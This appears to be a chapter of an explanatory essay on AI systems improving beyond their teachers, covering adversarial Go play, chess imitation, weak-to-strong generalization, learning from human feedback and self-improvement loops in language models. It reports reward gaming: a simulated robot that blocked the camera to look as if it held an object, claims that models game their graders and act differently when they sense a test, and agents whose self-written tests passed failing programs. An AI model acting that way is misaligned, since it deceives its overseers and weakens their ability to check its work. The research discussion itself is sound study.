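The second condition can fail even for very strong players. In 2023 an amateur won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned largely by playing itself. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly encircled a group of stones while drawing KataGo's moves elsewhere on the board, which a human opponent would probably have noticed. KataGo's excellent record came from games against opponents who did not play like this.

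### Learning from weaker teachers

AlphaZero had no human teachers, but even a program that learns by imitating people can sometimes do better than the best of them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence*. They trained neural networks only to continue the written records of chess games from a public website, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One network trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500.

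The networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score more than 90% against one rated 1000. The third network did no better than the best players in its training data.

The result depended on how the researchers chose moves from the network's probabilities. Suppose that 30% of players find the best move in a position, while the rest make ten different mistakes, 7% each. A network that imitates them faithfully will play the best move 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network can't outperform all the players it learned from, because its expected result is the average of theirs. But if the network always plays its most probable move, in effect taking a vote among the players, it will play the best move every time.

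Voting removes errors that differ from player to player, as averaging removes noise from a person's guesses, but it can preserve errors that many players share. If 40% of the players had fallen for the same trap, and that made it the most common move, the network would make the same mistake every time. Voting can also combine the skills of specialists. If some players are good only at openings and others only at endings, and their mistakes are random, the most common move can be right in both phases.

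Most of the improvement came from a few positions, probably ones where a weak player might blunder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. In support, they found that players' choices varied less in the games with the higher rating limit. They could measure this only in positions that occurred many times, and they compared only three sets of games, so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also stress that their network only removed errors and showed no sign of finding moves that a human expert could not have found. AlphaZero's advantage over people did not come only from removing errors.

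A student may also start out more capable than its teacher. Researchers at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained large language models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones. The large models generally became more accurate than their teachers, though less accurate than models trained on correct answers. The large models had already learned a great deal from text, so the teachers' answers may have mainly shown them what the task was.

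*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error will be lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. For a simpler case, suppose a city's true monthly temperatures follow a smooth curve, and the student can draw only curves of this kind. The teacher's estimates have an average squared error of 20, and the student draws the curve closest to them. If the average squared difference between that curve and the estimates is 8, Pythagoras's theorem implies that the student's average squared error is 12. The student does better because it cannot reproduce the teacher's irregular errors.

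The student will still reproduce the teacher's smooth errors, as the curves fitted to people's temperature estimates did. The 2025 paper therefore traces the method's main limits to the weak teacher and to what the training rewards. The teacher needs to be fairly accurate already, and its confidence should match how often it is right. Training should also stop before the student starts to copy the teacher's errors. The guarantee depends on its assumptions, so a supervisor can't conclude that a student is right just because it disagrees with her.

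### When people are the judges

A chess program can check its success against the rules, but for many tasks success can only be judged by people. A program that learns from their judgements can still outperform them, because people often recognise good work that they could not have produced. For example, someone who can't tell a joke well can still recognise a funny one. AI researchers use the term *generation-verification gap* for the extent to which a person or system judges answers better than it produces them.

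In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used a person's judgments to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. One program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to move in ways that the program rated highly. This took about 900 comparisons. The person did not need to know how the robot should move its joints, or even how to define a backflip.

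Another simulated robot was learning to pick up an object, and its training rewarded whatever looked right to the person watching. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object, which was easier than grasping it. Samuel's program could have taken a similar shortcut by counting squares to make its scores agree.

A judge's approval is therefore weaker evidence about a system that has trained on her ratings, because the training has selected for that approval. The opinion of a judge who played no part in the training is still an external check on what the system does. A second camera would have exposed the robot at once, but an equivalent check may be hard to find for a long report or a piece of advice.

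Developers later applied the method to language models, where it is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Christiano, who helped invent it, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports their warning that the method teaches systems to get high scores, not to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

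Christiano told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to the summary of his views in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, better ways of grading will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping control of *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

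These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and nobody has a record of similar predictions to compare them with. The argument about grading is stronger because it doesn't depend on the date. A system that learns from ratings learns whatever earns good ratings, and as systems surpass their judges, the judges will miss more mistakes.

### Building without a theory

In an early essay, Yudkowsky wrote that succeeding at general AI would require mastering rationality well enough to build a complete rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". On this view, people who cannot explain good reasoning in detail will not be able to build a machine that reasons well.

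As a claim about capability, this has turned out to be wrong. Nobody wrote down AlphaZero's chess knowledge, and nobody had a full theory of mathematical reasoning to give the systems that produced the proofs of 2026. Their designers did need explicit knowledge, but mostly about how to search and learn. This would not have surprised Ryle, who thought people usually become good at something before anyone can state its rules.

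Yudkowsky has a better case if success includes knowing what the machine will try to do. In *Vingean reflection*, he says that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, but that reasoning about how it searched gave them a well-justified belief that it was trying to win. The designers of AlphaZero could say much the same about its search and its training, though not about how its network judges a position. The designers of a language model trained on ratings know less about what it will try to do. They know that the training favoured answers that people rated highly, but that could have produced either a model that helps people or one that merely impresses them.

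People can build a capable system without a theory of how it thinks, but they have less basis for predicting what it will do in situations they haven't tested. An explicit design can also be wrong. Samuel could have explained every step of his program and still got one sign wrong, so that it gave pieces away. He would have noticed within a few games because that mistake is easy to see. A mistaken aim is harder to notice in a system that has learned to look good to the people judging it.

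### Teaching grandmasters

Researchers can sometimes recover part of a skill that a program has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The players attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, and then attempted new ones.

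All four players improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that goes beyond what people know but that people can still learn. The experiment is better evidence that people can learn it than a list of AlphaZero's moves would be, because the final positions were new to the players, so they could not answer from memory. But four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to this kind of exercise. The test also measured whether the players chose AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games afterwards.

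The researchers taught grandmasters the concepts by showing them example positions. A grandmaster could learn to find moves that apply a concept without being able to say what the positions had in common. The knowledge would then have passed from the machine to a person but still be tacit, and someone would have to put it into words before other players could learn it from a book.

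## Experiments with language models trained on their own output

A language model can practise on its own, somewhat as AlphaZero did. It answers a question many times, rates its answers, and trains on the ones it rated highest. The rules determined who won each of AlphaZero's chess games, but for many questions, a language model's own ratings are the only check on its answers during this training.

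### Generating, judging and training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the loop that most of these methods share:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. The same model scores them, for example by giving each a mark out of ten.
3. A program discards the answers with low scores.
4. The model trains on the rest, which makes it more likely to give answers like them. The loop can then start again.

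Researchers often use "self-improvement" to cover more than a closed loop, in which the model has only its own answers and its own judgements. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes any automated, repeated process in which a model gets better without people continually correcting it, even if another program does the judging.

The loop depends on judging which answers are good. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that if a model trains to reproduce all its own answers, good and bad, the best possible result is an exact copy of the model. In practice the copy will be a little worse, because a limited sample misses some of the rarer answers. In a simple version where each round draws N answers using the frequencies in the last sample, the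 chance that two random answers differ falls on average by a fraction 1/N per round. With 100 answers per round, this measure of variety halves on average after 69 rounds. Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*.

Mixing in outside data can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues show that the share of outside data can shrink towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Ignoring sampling error, if the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model's original error eventually disappears. If the share is instead 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever.

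### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model answers the same problem 100 times. It gets the right answer 30 times, makes the same plausible mistake 20 times, and makes various obvious mistakes the other 50 times. It then judges its answers, accepting the right ones and the plausible mistake and rejecting the obvious mistakes. It solved the problem 30% of the time but judged 80% of the answers correctly. Of the 50 answers it accepted, 30 are right, so after training on them it should be right about 60% of the time.

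Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from this filtering:

gap = J(filtered answers) − J(all answers)

J is the average score, which here is the share of answers that are right, so the gap is 60% − 30%, or 30 percentage points. They also use a relative gap, which divides this by the room for improvement to give 30/70, or 43%. They measure the gap before any training because training can raise a score in other ways, such as by teaching the model the format a test requires.

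Their definition requires more than a model being better at judging answers than at solving problems. A model that rejected all 100 answers would be right about the 70 wrong ones, but it would have nothing left to train on.

If the model in the example goes through the loop again, it will accept everything it writes, so the gap is now zero. It will keep making the plausible mistake 40% of the time, twice as often as it did at the start. Song and colleagues found that real models also stop improving after a few rounds, whatever their size, and that their answers become less varied.

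The experiments tested models from 2024 and earlier on school and competition mathematics, with 128 answers to each problem. Some of the smallest models solved a fair number of problems but gained nothing from filtering their answers. With some ways of judging answers, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model. The absolute gap grew when a stronger model judged the answers and shrank when a stronger model wrote them.

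Audrey Huang and colleagues call the loop's effect *sharpening*. Training shifts a model towards the answers it already rates highest, so that it gives them on the first attempt instead of having to search for them among many. This can make the model much more competent. But the model can't select a right answer it never writes, and if it prefers a wrong answer, sharpening makes that mistake more common.

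### Knights and knaves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested closed loops on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Carl says that he and Dora are both knaves. A knight could not say this, so Carl is a knave. His statement is therefore false, so Dora is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possibilities, from 8 with three people to 256 with eight.

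Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters. It wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. Qi and colleagues then trained it to prefer answers it had mostly accepted over answers it had mostly rejected. For comparison, they trained other copies using the true solutions. These are the percentages of new puzzles that the models solved:

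| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own judgements, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own judgements, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own judgements, small puzzles then larger | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True solutions, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| True solutions, small puzzles then larger | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

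With its own judgements, the model made about three fifths as much progress as it did with two rounds of true solutions. It also doubled its score on puzzles with six to eight people, although it had trained only on puzzles with up to five. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to larger puzzles, but it still failed four out of five of them. It did not improve very much on those with the true solutions either, so a lack of reliable judgements was only part of the difficulty.

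The figure of 44.8% slightly overstates the method's performance, because it came from the best of four settings for how consistently the model had to accept or reject an answer. The other three gave between 40.1% and 43.7%, and someone without the solutions would not have known which to choose.

The loop can still reduce the work of supplying solutions. One round with the model's own judgements followed by one with true solutions reached 53.3%, the same as two rounds with true solutions.

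Qi and colleagues tested for sharpening by measuring how often at least one of a model's 32 attempts at a puzzle was right. Training with the model's own judgements made its single attempts more accurate but left this rate largely unchanged. The model had mostly become more consistent at giving answers it could already find.

Qi and colleagues also trained the model on a broad collection of mathematics and science questions, including proofs, but it improved much less. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one test of competition mathematics and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on a test of school problems. They think the model often could not tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, though they could not rule out other explanations.

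### Correcting one's own answers

A model can also criticise a rejected answer and try again. This helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. If a model is right on 60 of 100 problems, then fixes a quarter of its 40 wrong answers and spoils a fifth of its 60 right ones, it gains 10 right answers but loses 12, leaving it with 58.

Qi and colleagues had models revise their answers in this way and then trained them on the pairs in which a rejected answer led to an accepted one. The one-billion-parameter model did not improve, and small models often turned right answers into wrong ones. The four-billion-parameter model rose to 42.2%, slightly higher than after one round without revision. The twelve-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached after one round with true solutions. This comparison may understate the gap, because the four-billion-parameter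 model gained nearly seven more points from a second round with true solutions, and the larger model might have improved too.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without informative feedback from outside. The twelve-billion-parameter model's result suggests that this depends on the model and the task. Knights-and-knaves puzzles suit self-correction well because anyone can check a proposed solution one statement at a time.

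### Recognising facts

Nobody can work out the final score of a basketball game from the rules of basketball. A model that can't recall the score may still recognise the right one, much as people recognise names they couldn't have produced.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this kind of gap arises by teaching eight models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. After further training on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

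Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions. The models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one, because nothing in their training marked it as wrong. A model in this state cannot use its own judgement to filter out outdated answers.

They found similar patterns in commercial models. When they asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, it would accept 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100, and keeping only those would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

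That estimate is probably too optimistic. The researchers made up the wrong scores, and a model is more likely to accept a wrong score that it produced itself. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could improve themselves in this way, and Song and colleagues had found that most of their older models gained nothing on factual questions. Asking the commercial models to reason for longer barely changed how often they recalled the right answer, as one would expect if the score was either in their memory or not.

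### Tests that agents write for themselves

AI agents that rewrite their own code can also write tests to check the new code before adopting it. Guo and colleagues examined how far such tests can be trusted. They had seven language models write programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could revise both its program and its tests. The models were not trained during the experiment, so any improvement had to be in the code. Guo and colleagues separately measured how well each program played, without telling the model.

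In all 35 combinations of model and game, the model's final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. Yet 15 of these programs played worse than one that pressed buttons at random. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost every point.

Some programs scored higher earlier than they did at the end. One program for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, improved to 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout, it passed nearly all of the tests its model had written. A model can build the same wrong assumption about how the ball moves into both the program and the tests, and then the tests will not reveal the mistake.

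The hidden games also differed somewhat from the ones the models expected, for instance by sometimes repeating the player's previous move. Even careful tests of the ordinary game would have been an imperfect guide to these conditions, so the results don't show that the models wrote easy tests on purpose.

Guo and colleagues give a simple limit on what such tests can achieve. Let α be the chance of rejecting a change that does no harm, and β the chance of accepting one that does. Then

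α + β ≥ 1 − d

where d measures how differently the available evidence turns out in the two cases, from 0 if it looks the same to 1 if there is no overlap. If a program passes all its tests whether or not a change has harmed it, d is 0 and the tests are no better than tossing a coin. Roxanne was in this position with her fuel gauge.

As a remedy, they added a fixed program that tested the old and new versions in further hidden games and kept the old one if the new one was clearly worse. The model was told only whether its change had succeeded. In Breakout, this raised the average final score of each of the six models they tried, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0, although results varied a lot between runs.

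Part of the benefit came from being able to undo changes. In a smaller comparison, in which four models each proposed the same number of changes, the final scores averaged 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the models kept or dropped changes according to their own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden games. In the larger set of runs, however, the hidden games did better than the models' own tests in all five cases where both finished.

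Scores on the hidden games could also be misleading. One change raised the score on them from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered performance in the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. When an external check uses only a few games, a worse program can score higher by chance.

### Adding outside answers

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops directly in a simulation. They defined 11,250 rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones, and chose 48 of them as targets. A learner saw the first 8 digits of a target's sequence and looked for rules that fitted. It then went through 14 rounds, gaining one more digit in each:

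| Source of the new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The true digit where the learner was least certain | 1.000 | 100% |

In the closed loop, accuracy stayed close to its starting level, little better than guessing. Yet in all three loops, the learner's chosen rule fitted every digit the learner had accepted, so the learner could not tell from this fit whether the rule was right.

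The design almost guaranteed this result. A rule always agrees with its own predictions, so adding them to the evidence can't count against it, but digits from outside can. If the 11,250 rules were spread evenly over the possible openings, an opening of 8 digits would leave about 44 of them, and telling 44 rules apart takes five or six yes-or-no answers. The learner that chose its own questions needed 5 rounds on average.

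The paper's title also claims that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, its term for constructing and testing explicit models such as programs or equations. The simulation doesn't establish this, because its learner was a small program that searched through a list of rules, not a language model, and it had no way to evaluate its own predictions before accepting them. Qi's models, which did have a way to evaluate their predictions, improved.

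A model can also obtain reliable answers without collecting any data, by writing programs and running them. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) used this method to teach models to reason about causes. A model writes a small simulated world as a Python program, in which each quantity depends on others by definite rules. For example, "wexu" might be twice "plim" plus a hidden number. If plim was 3 and wexu was 7, what would wexu have been if plim had been 5? The hidden number must be 1, so the answer is 11. Running the program gives the right answers to such questions, and the model can train on the questions and answers.

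Astorga and colleagues report that a model improved its causal reasoning by training on simulated worlds it had written itself. They describe this as one step of bootstrapping, so the result doesn't show how far repeated steps would go. The model supplied the questions and Python computed the answers, so the training had an external check. That check covered only the model's reasoning about the invented worlds, not whether the real world works the same way.

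### Why no automatic test is perfect

An agent that keeps rewriting itself would ideally have a test that accepts every real improvement and rejects everything else. In October 2026, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no program can do this for all possible changes and always reach a verdict. Their proof uses a proposal that refers to the test:

1. Give a program a score of 1 if it eventually prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. The current program prints 0, so its score is 0.
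2. Suppose there is a perfect test, which always reaches a verdict.
3. Write a new program that runs this test on itself. If the test accepts it, it prints 0. If the test rejects it, it prints 1.
4. If the test accepts the new program, the program scores 0 and is no improvement. If the test rejects it, the program scores 1 and is an improvement. The test is wrong either way, so it was not perfect.

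The same argument works for almost any score that depends only on what a program does. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their result is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide such questions about all other programs. They extend it to a seemingly easier task, in which a program has to find just one improvement among a series of proposals whenever there is one. Making the test random or secret doesn't help. Secrecy makes the troublesome program harder to write, but that program still exists.

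A time limit avoids the problem. Suppose each program gets one minute, and the test runs every proposal from a fixed, finite list for that long. The new program in step 3 would have to run the entire test within its own minute. It runs out of time and scores 0, so the test correctly rejects it. A program can then find an improvement whenever the list contains one, but "improvement" now means a better score within the time limit.

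Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong without self-reference. Suppose a program does ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long over each, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it do one task quickly and give up on another, which raises the timed score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, the program does five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Every update passes the test, but the true score has halved. Running the test occasionally with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

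The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that self-improvement is impossible or even difficult. A developer can use a test that misses some improvements, such as one that accepts a change only with a proof that it is better. This test never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones, a limitation much like the one Löb's theorem imposes on an agent trying to prove its successor safe. The theorem also doesn't cover tests in which a person makes the decision, though people wouldn't necessarily decide perfectly either. The gradual loss in the timed example seems the more practical worry, since developers do use time limits and the loss can happen without anyone writing a paradoxical program.

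### Self-improvement at Google DeepMind

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much this helps. One is a report covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment.

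*Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in late November that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's stronger competitive position. Faridi explains that the term covers techniques by which AI systems help improve later versions of themselves.

Both accounts could be true, because AI might do a lot of useful work without making the whole process much faster. If writing code takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI makes it five times as fast, the project still takes 84% as long as before. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting contributions that the index does not separate from other causes. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with an earlier trend, but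 the company chose the measure and was reporting on itself.

In both accounts, the work draws on information from outside the model. Engineers can see whether new code runs and whether a new model does better on tests it did not write, and in October people were still involved in most of the changes. If AI does speed up this work, it will have many external checks that Qi's puzzle-solving models lacked.
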